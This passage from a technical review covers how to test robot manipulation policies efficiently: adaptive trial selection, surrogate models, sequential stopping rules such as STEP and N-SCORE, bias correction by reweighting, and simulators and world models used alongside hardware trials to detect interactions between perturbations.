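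Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, call this negative interference. They simulated three statistical models, drawing 10,000 sets of true parameters for each, and checked whether a new observation would on average move belief towards or away from the truth. It moved belief away in 42% of cases for a linear model, 25% for a model of yes-or-no choices and 58% for a Gaussian process, though they note that simulation error probably affected the last figure more. The yes-or-no model is the closest to a robot trial. The figures depend on the chosen models and priors, so they can't be used to predict how often this will happen in robot tests, but they show that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

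Their analysis splits the total expected information into a part about the target and a part about the nuisance parameters once the target is known. They suggest alternating between the two scores but don't test a rule for when to switch. A simple version for a robot test could schedule some fresh nominal and single-family trials throughout the session, even when the hypothesis score for those cells is zero.

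Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, correct the score itself. They studied robots that explore in order to learn their own physical properties, such as mass and friction. Their method divides the Fisher information matrix into blocks for the critical parameters (k) and the nuisance parameters (n), then removes the apparent information that the two share:

I = F_kk − F_kn · F_nn⁻¹ · F_nk.

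This correction can be large. In the four-cell log-odds model from the previous section, with one trial in each cell, the matrix entry for the interaction β12 is 0.25. Adjusting for the other three unknowns reduces it to 0.027, about a ninth of that value. An evaluator who maximised the unadjusted figure would run every trial with both families perturbed, and so could never isolate the interaction.

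In simulations of two legged robots, a wheeled vehicle and a robot hand, the adjusted score improved predictions of the robot's motion by 22% over a version that ignored the nuisance parameters, and by 35% over one that tried to learn every parameter. The errors in the parameter estimates were often similar. These results concern exploration, not policy testing, but the same algebra applies.

### Smooth surrogates miss abrupt failures

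A Gaussian process with the similarity formula above assumes that performance changes gradually. A policy may instead work until the camera has turned 9 degrees and fail completely at 10, where the cup leaves the picture. If the length scale for the camera is 10 degrees and the noise is as before, 20 trials at 8 degrees remove 88% of the model's variance at 10 degrees. A mapping score will then favor trials at other angles, although nobody has run a trial at 10 degrees.

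Length scales can hide interactions too. Suppose dimming the lamp does no harm while the camera is in its usual place. If the early trials vary lighting mostly with the camera there, the model will give lighting a very long length scale and treat bright and dim cells as nearly identical everywhere. It will then predict that dimming does no harm when the camera is moved, and assign little expected information to the trials that would test this.

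The evaluator can guard against both problems by running perhaps one trial in five on randomly drawn cells and comparing the results with the surrogate's predictions. If these random trials reveal a sharp drop, the evaluator can fit separate models on either side of it. For families without a natural distance, such as reworded instructions, it is safer to treat each version as a separate category. The starting trials are a good time to test the pairs of apparently harmless families recommended earlier.

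### One-step choices ignore the set-up

The basic loop picks each trial as though it were the last. Rainforth and colleagues call this greedy, because it ignores how an early choice can make later trials more or less informative. On hardware, the loop also ignores the time spent moving equipment. Dividing each trial's expected information by the time it takes, including setup, can account for this.

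However, dividing expected information by the time needed for a single trial can be misleading. Suppose each trial takes one minute, and the cell worth 0.066 bits also requires a ten-minute camera move. Another cell needs no move, and its predictions of 67% and 51% make a trial there worth 0.021 bits.

| | Camera cell | Cell that needs no move |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 0.066 bits in 11 minutes (0.006 per minute) | 0.021 bits in 1 minute (0.021 per minute) |
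| Ten trials | 0.47 bits in 20 minutes (0.023 per minute) | 0.19 bits in 10 minutes (0.019 per minute) |

An evaluator who scores single trials would leave the camera where it is, while one who scores blocks of ten would move it, because the ten trials share the effort of moving it. Later results partly repeat earlier ones, so ten trials provide less than ten times the information of one, and the score must be calculated for the whole block.

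A more ambitious remedy is to plan the whole sequence. Deep adaptive design, which Rainforth and colleagues review, uses simulated experiments to train a neural network to choose designs that maximise the total information over all the steps. During the real experiment, the network takes the results so far and outputs the next design almost instantly. In published comparisons it has chosen better designs than the greedy approach, but long experiments and choices from a fixed list, such as which families to switch on, remain difficult for these methods. With a few dozen cells and one or two slow families, choosing blocks is probably good enough.

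### A wrong model puts trials in the wrong place

Unlike an ordinary analysis, an adaptive test uses its model to decide which data to collect as well as to interpret them, so a mistake in the model can prevent the evaluator from collecting the evidence that would expose it. Rainforth and colleagues give linear regression as an extreme example. The most informative inputs for estimating a straight line are always at the two ends of the range, whatever the prior, so the experimenter never tests the middle, where a curve would show. Similarly, if the model in a robot test assumes that camera angle has a straight-line effect, the test could leave out the moderate angles that are most common in use.

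The two hypotheses with numbers from earlier carry a similar risk. With equal prior odds, their predictions give these values:

| Families perturbed together | Robust | Interpolating | Information per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 67% | 51% | 0.021 bits |
| 3 | 57% | 24% | 0.082 bits |
| 4 | 48% | 9% | 0.148 bits |
| 6 | 34% | less than 1% | 0.179 bits |

A method that relies on these predictions would run most of its early trials with all six families perturbed. Like the T-optimal design, it would depend on the assumption that larger groups of perturbations have no effect beyond those of their pairs. Suppose a policy has a ρ of 1 for every pair but succeeds in only 5% of trials when all six families are perturbed. It would fail ten of these trials in a row 60% of the time, and the evaluator would then put the odds that the policy interpolates at 60 to 1.

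If the evaluator accounts for this doubt in advance, by having the robust hypothesis give equal weight to success rates of 34% and 5% in that cell, the expected information from a trial there falls from 0.179 to 0.091 bits. The evaluator can also test only pairs and groups of three, where a failure is easier to explain. Adding a third hypothesis, that the policy copes with pairs but not with larger groups, would avoid forcing such a policy into one of the other two.

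The harm done by a wrong prior depends on the aim of the test. In simulations described in *Knowing what to know*, an adaptive method estimated parameters better than a fixed design when both started from the same wrong priors. This held for a 31-question ability test and a 100-trial memory test. In the memory test, though, a fixed design with the right prior generally did better than an adaptive one with a misleading prior. A prior spread widely over the possible parameter values eventually gave estimates nearly as accurate as those from the correct prior.

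Choosing between models was more fragile. With misleading priors, the adaptive method could reach the wrong model faster than other designs did. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Design Optimization* that the method's score can be rewritten in terms of Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The method therefore selects trials that are expected to strongly favor one model over another, and if the priors are wrong, the evidence may favor the wrong model.

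This is a reason for caution in robot tests, because deciding whether a policy interpolates is a choice between models. Statisticians are working on more general remedies, such as the methods in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). For now, it is probably safest to start with a small fixed design that covers the nominal condition, each perturbation family on its own, and a selection of pairs. The evaluator can set wide priors from those results, then use the hypothesis score to allocate the remaining trials among cells whose predictions have held up so far.

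## What adaptive selection has saved in robot tests

Adaptive selection is worthwhile only if it finds the right answer sooner. Checking this requires knowing the right answer, which Liao and colleagues found by testing a real robot arm in every configuration it could reach. They then worked out how quickly different ways of choosing trials would have revealed the same pattern.

### A complete grid on a real arm

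They ran π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a UR5e arm and fine-tuned it separately for three tasks: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height (1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level) and the scene camera's position (back, right or back-right). The arm could reach 804 configurations in each of the first two tasks and 723 in the third. Testing all 2,331 once, at about a minute each, would take roughly 39 hours.

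They then replayed tests of 100 trials by looking up each result in this grid. They chose all 100 configurations at random in the random tests, but only the first 30 in the adaptive tests, where they used a surrogate and an acquisition function to choose the other 70. After each trial, they compared the surrogate's predictions with the whole grid using root mean squared error and log-likelihood. Root mean squared error measures how far the predicted scores are from the real ones. Log-likelihood measures how much probability the surrogate gave to the real scores, so it also penalises overconfidence.

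Adaptive selection typically matched random testing's best error with 20 to 40 fewer trials, and its best log-likelihood with 50 to 65 fewer. Of the combinations of model and selection rule tested, a deep ensemble with BALD did best overall. Adaptive results also varied less between replays, which matters to an evaluator who runs the test only once.

Some of this gain may come from the surrogate rather than the choice of trials. Liao and colleagues always fitted a Gaussian process to the random trials, while the best adaptive combination used a deep ensemble. The log-likelihood figures also suggest this. If random testing reached its best value at trial 100, the adaptive tests matched it after 35 to 50 trials, the first 30 of which were random, so 5 to 20 chosen trials would have achieved as much as 70 random ones. A surrogate with better uncertainty estimates is a more likely explanation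 for much of that gain, and an evaluator could fit the same surrogate to random trials.

### Trials saved and minutes saved

The replay counted trials but not the work of moving equipment between them. The camera and the table have nine combined settings. An evaluator who draws 100 random configurations beforehand can sort them by setting and make only eight changes. Adaptively chosen trials can't be sorted in advance, because each configuration depends on the previous result. The tabulated figures assume that the 30 starting trials are sorted, that the chosen trials are spread evenly across the nine settings, and that each trial takes a minute, not counting equipment changes.

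| | Random test | Adaptive, 20 trials saved | Adaptive, 40 trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Changes of camera or table | 8 | about 52 | about 35 |
| Total time if a change takes 1 minute | 108 minutes | 132 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Total time if a change takes 5 minutes | 140 minutes | 342 minutes | 233 minutes |

When the adaptive test saves 40 trials, it is faster only if a change takes less than about 90 seconds. When it saves 20, the limit is about 27 seconds. Choosing blocks of trials, as suggested earlier, would recover some of the time, but Liao and colleagues did not test how much that would reduce accuracy.

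### What the unfamiliar conditions tested

The demonstrations used table heights of 1 and 3 inches and cameras at the back and the right. The new height (2 inches) and the new camera position (back-right) lie between these, so they test interpolation. Even so, in one part of the cup task, the average score was 0.28 out of 3 with the new camera position, compared with 0.68 and 0.60 with the two trained positions.

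For object position, however, the demonstrations covered the bottom-left and top-right quarters of the table. The other two quarters pair familiar horizontal and vertical ranges in new ways, so they test composition, though within a single perturbation family. None of the new conditions lies outside the trained range.

Liao and colleagues found that position affected performance most, the camera slightly less and table height least. They warn that this ranking depends on the size of each change, which was about 6 inches for position, 2.5 feet for the camera and only 1 inch for the table.

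They also report that the effects of unfamiliar factors roughly add up. For example, the loss from a new camera position and a new height together was close to the sum of the separate losses. This is weak evidence that policies handle combinations well. The height change was mild, an inch between two trained heights, and when one of two effects is small, their sum will be close to the combined effect on almost any scale. LIBERO-CTRL combined six mostly unfamiliar changes and found that up to a third of outcomes changed.

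The same experiment also contains a large interaction. Before collecting extra demonstrations for the pot task, Liao and colleagues recorded these average scores, out of 6, for object positions on the left half of the table:

| | Camera at the back | Camera at the right |
|---|---|---|
| Table at 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Table at 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |

Lowering the table reduces the average score by 0.63 points when the camera is at the back, and moving the camera reduces it by 0.23 when the table is high. If the two effects simply added together, the average with both changes would be 3.20, but it was 1.00. The four averages come from 218 configurations. If the configurations are split about equally among the averages, this 2.20-point gap is roughly three standard errors, even if the scores were as widely spread as the scale allows.

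Both heights and both camera positions were in the training data. If the demonstrations never combined the low table with the right-hand camera, an interpolating policy would be expected to have this problem. If they did, the combination itself is harder. Either way, a test that started from the high table and the back camera and varied one factor at a time would have missed the problem.

Liao and colleagues also measured the savings on a single base policy. They ran one trial per configuration because they judged the policy consistent enough not to need repeats. But every method's error levelled off above zero, which they suggest may be due to randomness in the policy or inconsistent scoring. Without repeated trials, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error a better method could remove.

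### Choosing among policies and tasks

Testing several policies on many tasks poses a similar problem, since running every pair many times would take too long. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) choose which policy to run on which task next. Their surrogate, a mixture density network, estimates how similar tasks are from their wording, so a policy's results at picking up a red mug inform the prediction for a red bottle.

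Changing tasks means rearranging objects, so they divide the expected information from a trial by a term that grows with the cost of switching to it:

score = I(policy, task)/(1 + λ·c),

where I is the expected information, c is the cost of switching from the current task, and λ sets how much that cost matters. When no switch is needed, c is zero and the score is just the expected information. If c is in minutes, each trial takes one minute and λ is 1, the score is the information per minute for a single trial. As the earlier camera example showed, such a score can leave the camera in place even when a block of ten trials would justify moving it.

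Anwar and colleagues tested the method on four existing sets of results from real robots and simulators. It estimated average performance better than random selection did, but it estimated the full distribution of outcomes barely better. An evaluator who wants to know how often a policy nearly succeeds would therefore gain little from using it.

The published abstract reports a "50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance" for a fixed cost. This most likely means that the error in the estimates was about half that of the comparison method at the same cost, although the wording literally describes estimates half as large. The figure does not show how many trials the method saves at equal accuracy, which could be more or less than half.

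The cost term would work just as well for perturbation families, but similarity of wording would not, because it gives no information about how a camera shift combines with a dim lamp.

### Searching for failures

Other adaptive methods look for conditions that make a robot fail. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, mapped the failures of a simulated arm doing pick-and-place tasks, controlled by a fixed script rather than a learned policy. Kim varied eight properties, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles, and spread 10,000 trials evenly over their ranges. For each continuous property, Kim then found the range in which average success was between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 trials where these ranges overlapped.

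The extra trials raised the AUC of a statistical model of failure from 0.754 to 0.780. (The AUC is the chance that the model rates a random failure as riskier than a random success.) This gain doesn't establish a saving in trials, because Kim gives the same 0.754 for 10,000 evenly spread trials and for 20,000, and only estimates the result of searching near the boundary from the start. The search also considers one property at a time. A range of masses with 50% average success might contain only easy and hopeless combinations of mass and friction. By Kim's figures, the second stage's coverage of the boundary zone was 31.1%, less than the roughly 40% expected from sampling the same narrowed ranges evenly.

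Kim's results also show that an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. Kim concludes that low friction and high mass together are worse than their separate effects predict, but the fitted coefficients imply the opposite on the log-odds scale that the model uses. For a 0.1 kg object, they give 79% success at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 39% at 0.3. For a 1 kg object, they give 49% at 0.8 and 23% at 0.3. Adding the separate effects on the log-odds scale would predict 14% for the heavy object at low friction. Multiplying them as ratios of success rates would predict 24%, so ρ is about 0.96 and there is hardly any interaction on that scale.

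Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for failures of learned policies. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers at once in simulation, including object positions, the camera's pose, the light's position and the table's colour. It works in rounds:

1. An optimiser proposes eight scenes. If a proposal makes the instruction false, for instance by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, a repair step moves the objects as little as possible to make it true again.
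2. The policy attempts each scene four times. If it fails all four, the scene counts as having no failures, because it may be impossible.
3. The method records the policy's internal activity at the start of each scene and files scenes with similar activity together.
4. The optimiser gets a high score for scenes that cause more failures than similar earlier ones, and uses the scores to make its next proposals.

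The second step steers the search away from scenes so hard that the policy always fails, which is a real risk with 25 parameters. When Zhao and colleagues sampled all the parameters uniformly from their full ranges, none of about 800 scenes produced both successes and failures for π0-FAST. The third step keeps the search from returning many versions of one failure.

For each policy and search method, they set aside some of the scenes in which the policy had both succeeded and failed, and retested the policy in them. The table gives the results before any further training.

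| Policy | Standard tasks | Scenes from random sampling | Scenes from a search for failures alone | Scenes from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

π0.5 does best on the scenes from random sampling and worst on those from Q-DEG, and the ranking of all three policies reverses. That is possible because each policy faced scenes chosen for its own failures. Even the random column is not an estimate of success under random perturbations, because it leaves out the scenes that a policy always passed and those it always failed.

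### Why finding failures and estimating reliability need different trials

Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in mild conditions and 40% of the time in harsh ones. At a site where conditions are mild on 90% of days and harsh on the rest, its true reliability is 89.5%. The table compares two ways of using 100 trials.

| | Trials in proportion to days | Trials aimed at failures |
|---|---|---|
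| Mild and harsh trials | 90 and 10 | 20 and 80 |
| Failures expected | about 10 | 49 |
| Success rate over all the trials | 89.5% | 51% |
| Standard error of reliability after reweighting | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |

The second plan finds almost five times as many failures, which helps an engineer who wants to study and fix them. But its overall success rate badly understates the policy's reliability. The evaluator can correct this by weighting the mild and harsh results by the share of days each condition occurs, though the corrected figure is less precise because only 20 trials represent 90% of days. The second plan would need almost three times as many trials to match the first plan's precision.

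Reweighting also requires the evaluator to know how likely each condition was to be included in the test. This is easy with two groups and a fixed split, much harder when an optimiser has chosen the scenes, and impossible for conditions the method could never select. A practical compromise is to reserve a random sample for estimating reliability and report the search results separately.

The worst conditions are not necessarily the best source of training data. Liao and colleagues collected one set of extra cup demonstrations where they had seen the policy fail and another where the surrogate confidently predicted very low scores. Demonstrations from the observed failures raised the average score by 0.61 points, compared with 0.45 for those from the predicted failures, although the latter targeted harder configurations. Q-DEG, which keeps only scenes that the policy sometimes passes, produced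 better training data for π0.5. After π0.5 was fine-tuned on its own successful runs, its success rate on the held-out Q-DEG scenes rose from 38.0% to 81.8%.

Testing for interpolation requires another set of trials. A search may find that a policy fails with the camera moved and the lamp dimmed, but to calculate ρ, the evaluator also needs to test each change alone at the same severity.

### Simulated trials as a supplement

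Simulation can replace some real trials if the evaluator measures how wrong it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, simulate a large number of configurations and run a small random sample of them on the real robot as well. With n real trials and N further simulated ones, the estimate of real success is

(1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i) + (1/(n + N)) Σ f_i,

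where Y is the real outcome and f the simulated one. The first sum covers only the paired trials and corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of all the simulated trials, but in the 50 configurations with both kinds of trial, it succeeds in 75% of the simulated ones and 60% of the real ones. The correction is −15 points, so the estimate is 65%.

The method saved 20 to 25% of hardware trials in experiments. If real and simulated outcomes have equal variance and simulated trials are plentiful, the method's estimate is more precise than one from real trials alone only when the correlation between paired outcomes is above 0.5. A correlation of 0.6 would then save about 20% of the real trials. *X4Val* does not need paired trials. It trains its predictor on 5,000 simulated trials and then adjusts it with 100 real ones. The predictor can then estimate success in new block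 arrangements from the operator's photographs, without the policy being run.

Badithela and colleagues do not use the simulator to choose the real trials. If an evaluator ran real trials only where the simulated policy failed, the plain formula would take the correction for the simulator's errors in those cases and apply it everywhere else. An evaluator can still use the simulator to choose real trials if every configuration has a known chance of selection and the correction weights the results accordingly.

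A simulator can also be too different from reality, or from another simulator, to help. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO data and recorded 97.65% success on one LIBERO suite. The same policy failed all 68 of ROBOGATE's scenarios, including those with standard objects and lighting, and so did six other learned policies. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the objects, camera placement and layouts also differed. If a policy fails in a simulator even under nominal conditions, tests there can't show which perturbations matter.

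### World models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images instead of real ones, so nobody has to build a simulation by hand or reset a table between trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) replayed a set of real-robot evaluations for eight policies in 100 GPU hours. Its scores correlated better with the policies' real-robot ranking as the number of trials rose.

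*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations between real and predicted performance on four tasks, though policies scored slightly higher in the world model. Such a model can help identify the better policies before anyone uses a robot. However, the 20 starting arrangements for each task came from the range the model was trained on, so the correlations don't show how well it predicts the effect of an unfamiliar perturbation.

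Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *WorldFailBench*. They used an ordinary simulator to find pairs of similar scenes, such as two positions of a basket, where a policy succeeded less often in one scene than in the other. They then ran the same policies in seven world models. On two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change in success. This may be because robot datasets contain mostly successes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that when a world model was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, 90% of its predictions for failed actions on a real arm looked like successes. Adding failures made by altering the actions in those demonstrations reduced this to 33%.

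A world model that understates every drop in success can also hide an interaction. In the running example, a policy succeeds in 95% of nominal trials, 80% with either family perturbed alone and 50% with both, so ρ is 0.74. A world model that showed only half of each loss would predict 87.5% for each family alone and 72.5% for the pair, giving a ρ of 0.90. An evaluator who used these predictions to plan real trials might skip the pair as harmless.

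World models therefore seem safer for shortlisting policies than for ruling out combinations of perturbations. If an evaluator uses one to choose real trials, some of those trials should test combinations that the model predicts the policy will pass.

### Savings when testing combinations

None of these studies measured how many trials adaptive selection saves in telling a robust policy from an interpolating one. Liao and colleagues came closest, because their grid includes crossed cells, but they measured the error of the whole map. An accurate map can still give a poor estimate of an interaction, because an interaction combines four of its values. If each average in the pot-task table had an independent error of half a point, the interaction would have an error of a full point. These results therefore don't justify cutting the number of trials by 20 to 40% when testing combinations.

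## Stopping early and keeping the result valid

Even when two policies are equally good, one can lead by chance for a while, so an evaluator who checks after every trial and stops at the first significant difference may be stopping during a lucky streak. An ordinary 5% test keeps its stated error rate only if the evaluator runs it once, after a number of trials chosen in advance. If two policies are equally good, testing ten times at equal intervals gives about a 19% chance of at least one significant result, and testing 50 times gives about a 32% chance. Even adding 50 trials to an inconclusive first 50 and testing again raises the chance to about 8%.

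*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in simulation when Barnard's test, a standard comparison of two success rates, is run after every trial. The paper's method, STEP, is a sequential test that requires stronger evidence at each check, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole test stays within the stated limit.

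### How STEP decides when to stop

The evaluator runs the two policies in pairs, one trial each, and scores every trial as a success or a failure. Most of the work happens before the first trial:

1. The evaluator chooses the acceptable chance of a false alarm, say 5%, and the largest number of trials they are willing to run per policy.
2. They divide the 5% equally over the possible stopping points. With a maximum of 50 pairs, each pair adds 0.1 percentage points to the allowance, which reaches 0.4% after four pairs and 5% after 50.
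3. For a range of success rates that both policies might share, a computer calculates the chance of reaching each combination of success counts without having stopped earlier.
4. A linear programme marks as many combinations as possible as stopping points, while keeping the chance of a false alarm within the allowance for every shared success rate.
5. During the test, the evaluator looks up the current counts. The rule tells them to declare one policy better or to run another pair. If they reach the maximum without a decision, they report that the test was inconclusive.

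Suppose one policy succeeds and the other fails in each of the first four pairs. If the policies were equally good, the chance of this result would be at most 0.25⁴, or 0.39%. That is just within the 0.4% allowance, so a test that had used none of the allowance earlier could stop after these four pairs.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to complete sets of hardware trials, to find out when it would have stopped.

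| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials run on each side | STEP's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: two stages of training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill: one policy with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: one policy with distracting objects in 40% and 20% of scenes | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
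| The same carrot task: two policies, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

The spill comparison, a small perturbation test, would have needed 16 trials instead of 100. Setting the maximum at 500 instead of 50 would have delayed the decisions only slightly, to 13 trials per side for the spill and 23 for the towel. But gaps of 8 or 9 points were too small to detect with 100 trials per side, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator would have to allow up to 500 to detect them.

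The method assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions of interest, but the towel trials used five starting arrangements ten times each. The result is therefore good evidence about those five arrangements and weaker evidence about others. Stopping early also exaggerates the difference between policies. In the four-pair example, the observed gap is 100 points regardless of the true gap. An evaluator who needs to know how large the gap is, not just which policy is better, should run a fixed number of further trials.

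### Using progress scores

STEP cannot use progress scores. *Beyond Binary Success* introduces a successor, N-SCORE, for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum. It works like a series of bets. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the evaluator multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r1 − r0),

where r1 and r0 are the new and old policies' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1. When the evidence reaches 20, the evaluator can declare the new policy better at the 5% level.

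If the new policy is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the test runs. The stake may depend on earlier results, but the evaluator has to set it before seeing the next pair. With a stake of 0.5, a pair in which the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.3 multiplies the evidence by 1.25. A stake of 1 would multiply it by 1.5, but then a single pair in which the new policy scored 0 and the old one 1 would reduce the evidence to zero permanently.

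The 5% is the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. The paper's main theorem misstates it as the chance that a declared improvement is false. If very few of the policies tested are real improvements, most of the declared improvements could still be false.

*Beyond Binary Success* replays comparisons from the TRI LBM Team's study. The hardware comparisons used 500 trials, with 50 per policy on each of five tasks. STEP would have needed 376 of them using success or failure, and N-SCORE would have needed 286 using progress scores. In simulation, STEP would have needed 1,280 of 2,000 trials and N-SCORE 598, two thirds of them on a single task where it never reached a decision. Much of the reduction comes from using progress scores, since an older betting method needed only 260 hardware trials with the same scores. However, comparing progress is different from comparing success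 rates, because a policy can make more progress on average without finishing more often.

### A sequential test for interactions

Neither paper tests for interactions, but the betting argument extends to ρ. The evaluator runs one trial in each of the four cells for a pair of families, each from its own starting state. With Y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, they multiply the evidence by

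1 + ξ(Y10·Y01 − Y11·Y00).

If ρ is at least 1, then s10·s01 is no larger than s11·s00, and the average multiplier is at most 1. The evaluator can therefore check the evidence after every group of four trials and reject the robust hypothesis for that pair at the 5% level once the evidence reaches 20.

In the running example, where the success rates are 95%, 80%, 80% and 50%, this test takes about 450 trials on average with the best stake, 0.33. A fixed one-sided test needs about as many for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. The sequential test saves more trials when the interaction is stronger than expected. If ρ were 0.5, it would stop after about 130 trials on average, again with the best stake. An evaluator who has to guess the stake will need somewhat more trials.

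### How adaptive choice biases the average

Stopping rules determine when a test ends, but choosing cells adaptively biases the plain average over trials, as in the earlier example of trials aimed at failures. Suppose the success rate is 0.9 in half the cells and 0.4 in the other half, so the average across cells is 0.65. If an adaptive method runs 80% of its trials in the harder half, the plain average over trials will be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

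*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows how to reweight the results when the method selects trials at random with known probabilities. Here a trial in the easier half gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a trial in the harder half gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which brings the average back to 0.65.

The weights can also add a lot of noise. If each of 100 trials has an 80% chance of being drawn from the harder half, the weighted success rate has a standard error of 9.1 points, compared with 4.8 for plain random sampling. Calculating the weighted failure rate instead and subtracting it from 1 reduces the standard error to 4.4 points, because the easier trials carry the large weights and seldom fail.

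The formula is more complicated when the method tests each configuration only once, as Liao and colleagues did, because the remaining pool keeps shrinking. For a pool of N configurations and M trials, Farquhar and colleagues give the m-th result the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the chance that the method had of picking that configuration at that step. Under uniform random selection, every weight is 1. With 800 configurations and 100 trials, a first pick that was twice as likely as average gets a weight of 0.56, and one that was half as likely gets 1.88.

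Because every cell needs some chance of selection, the method can't always choose the cell with the highest acquisition score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise following the score. If one trial in five is chosen at random, and the method can return to cells it has already tested, no weight exceeds 5.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used these weights in *Active Testing* to estimate the error of image classifiers from fewer labelled pictures. They needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. This reduction depended on a surrogate model to predict where the classifier would be wrong. When they used one classifier's own uncertainty instead, the estimate was less accurate than with random sampling. A score like BALD, which did best at mapping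 Liao and colleagues' grid, did poorly at estimating average error. This is because it avoids inputs with noisy outcomes, which also affect the average.

### Filling in untested cells with a surrogate

The evaluator can instead fit a surrogate to the results and average its predictions over every cell, tested or not. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) found this more accurate than weighting when evaluating image classifiers. The evaluator can then select cells by any rule, and an unlucky early choice doesn't carry a large weight for the rest of the test. However, the estimate depends on the surrogate's accuracy. If the surrogate smooths over an abrupt failure, the average will be too high, and the calculation won't reveal the error.

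A combined estimate uses weighted trial results to correct the surrogate's bias, and the surrogate's predictions to reduce the noise from weighting. Like the earlier correction for an imperfect simulator, it adds the average error in the trials to the average prediction over all cells, but here each error (Y minus the prediction) is weighted. Suppose the surrogate correctly predicts 0.9 for the easier half but predicts 0.5 for the harder half, where the true rate is 0.4. The average prediction is 0.70 and the weighted errors average −0.05, so the estimate is 0.65. With 100 trials, its standard error is about 4.3 points, less than half that of the weighted success rate. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) gives the general formula, in which each prediction uses only the results of earlier trials. The selection probabilities must still be known.

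Even the success rate within a single cell can be biased. Suppose a search for failures runs two trials in every cell, then two more only in cells where at least one trial failed. A cell with a true success rate of 50% will have an expected measured rate of 56%, because early failures are averaged with further trials but two early successes are left at 100%. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) cites work by Nie and colleagues on the opposite bias, which arises when a method keeps returning to whatever looks best. Such biases affect ρ directly, since it compares individual cells.

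The usual confidence intervals are also generally invalid when an experimenter combines adaptive sampling with early stopping, according to *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026). That paper instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid whenever the experiment stops. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) constructs a confidence sequence for searches that concentrate on failures. The search can use all earlier results, but it has to fix the selection probabilities before the next outcome is known. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adds that the weights need a known upper limit. The random fifth of the trials would supply that limit.

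### Searching over many pairs

If an evaluator tests all 15 pairs of six families at the 5% level and no pair interacts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. This assumes the tests are independent, but in practice they share nominal and single-family trials, which changes the figure somewhat. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for the LIBERO-Plus pairs, lowers the threshold for each pair to 0.33%.

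Even without a significance test, the worst pair will look worse than it is. Suppose ρ is exactly 1 for all 15 pairs and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, as in the 640-trial half fraction described earlier. The lowest of the 15 estimates will then average about 0.74, so chance alone would make one pair appear to meet the 0.75 criterion for interpolation, even for a perfectly robust policy.

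The remedy is to use the search only to choose pairs, then test those pairs with new trials and exclude the search data from the calculation. The threshold then needs adjusting only for the number of pairs chosen. The table gives the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction in the running example, with equal numbers in the four cells.

| Pairs tested | Threshold for each | Trials per pair |
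|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 550 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 730 |
| 15 | 0.33% | 1,000 |

Confirming three nominees takes about 2,200 trials, compared with 15,000 for testing every pair separately to the same standard. However, the search may miss a pair with a real interaction.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary. Holm's method starts with the same 0.33% threshold, but each time a pair passes, it divides the full 5% among the pairs that remain. After one pair passes, the threshold for the other 14 rises to 0.36%, and for the last pair it would be 5%. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines a more general version of this idea with N-SCORE to rank several policies. With four policies (six comparisons), this method needed about half as many hardware trials as Bonferroni.

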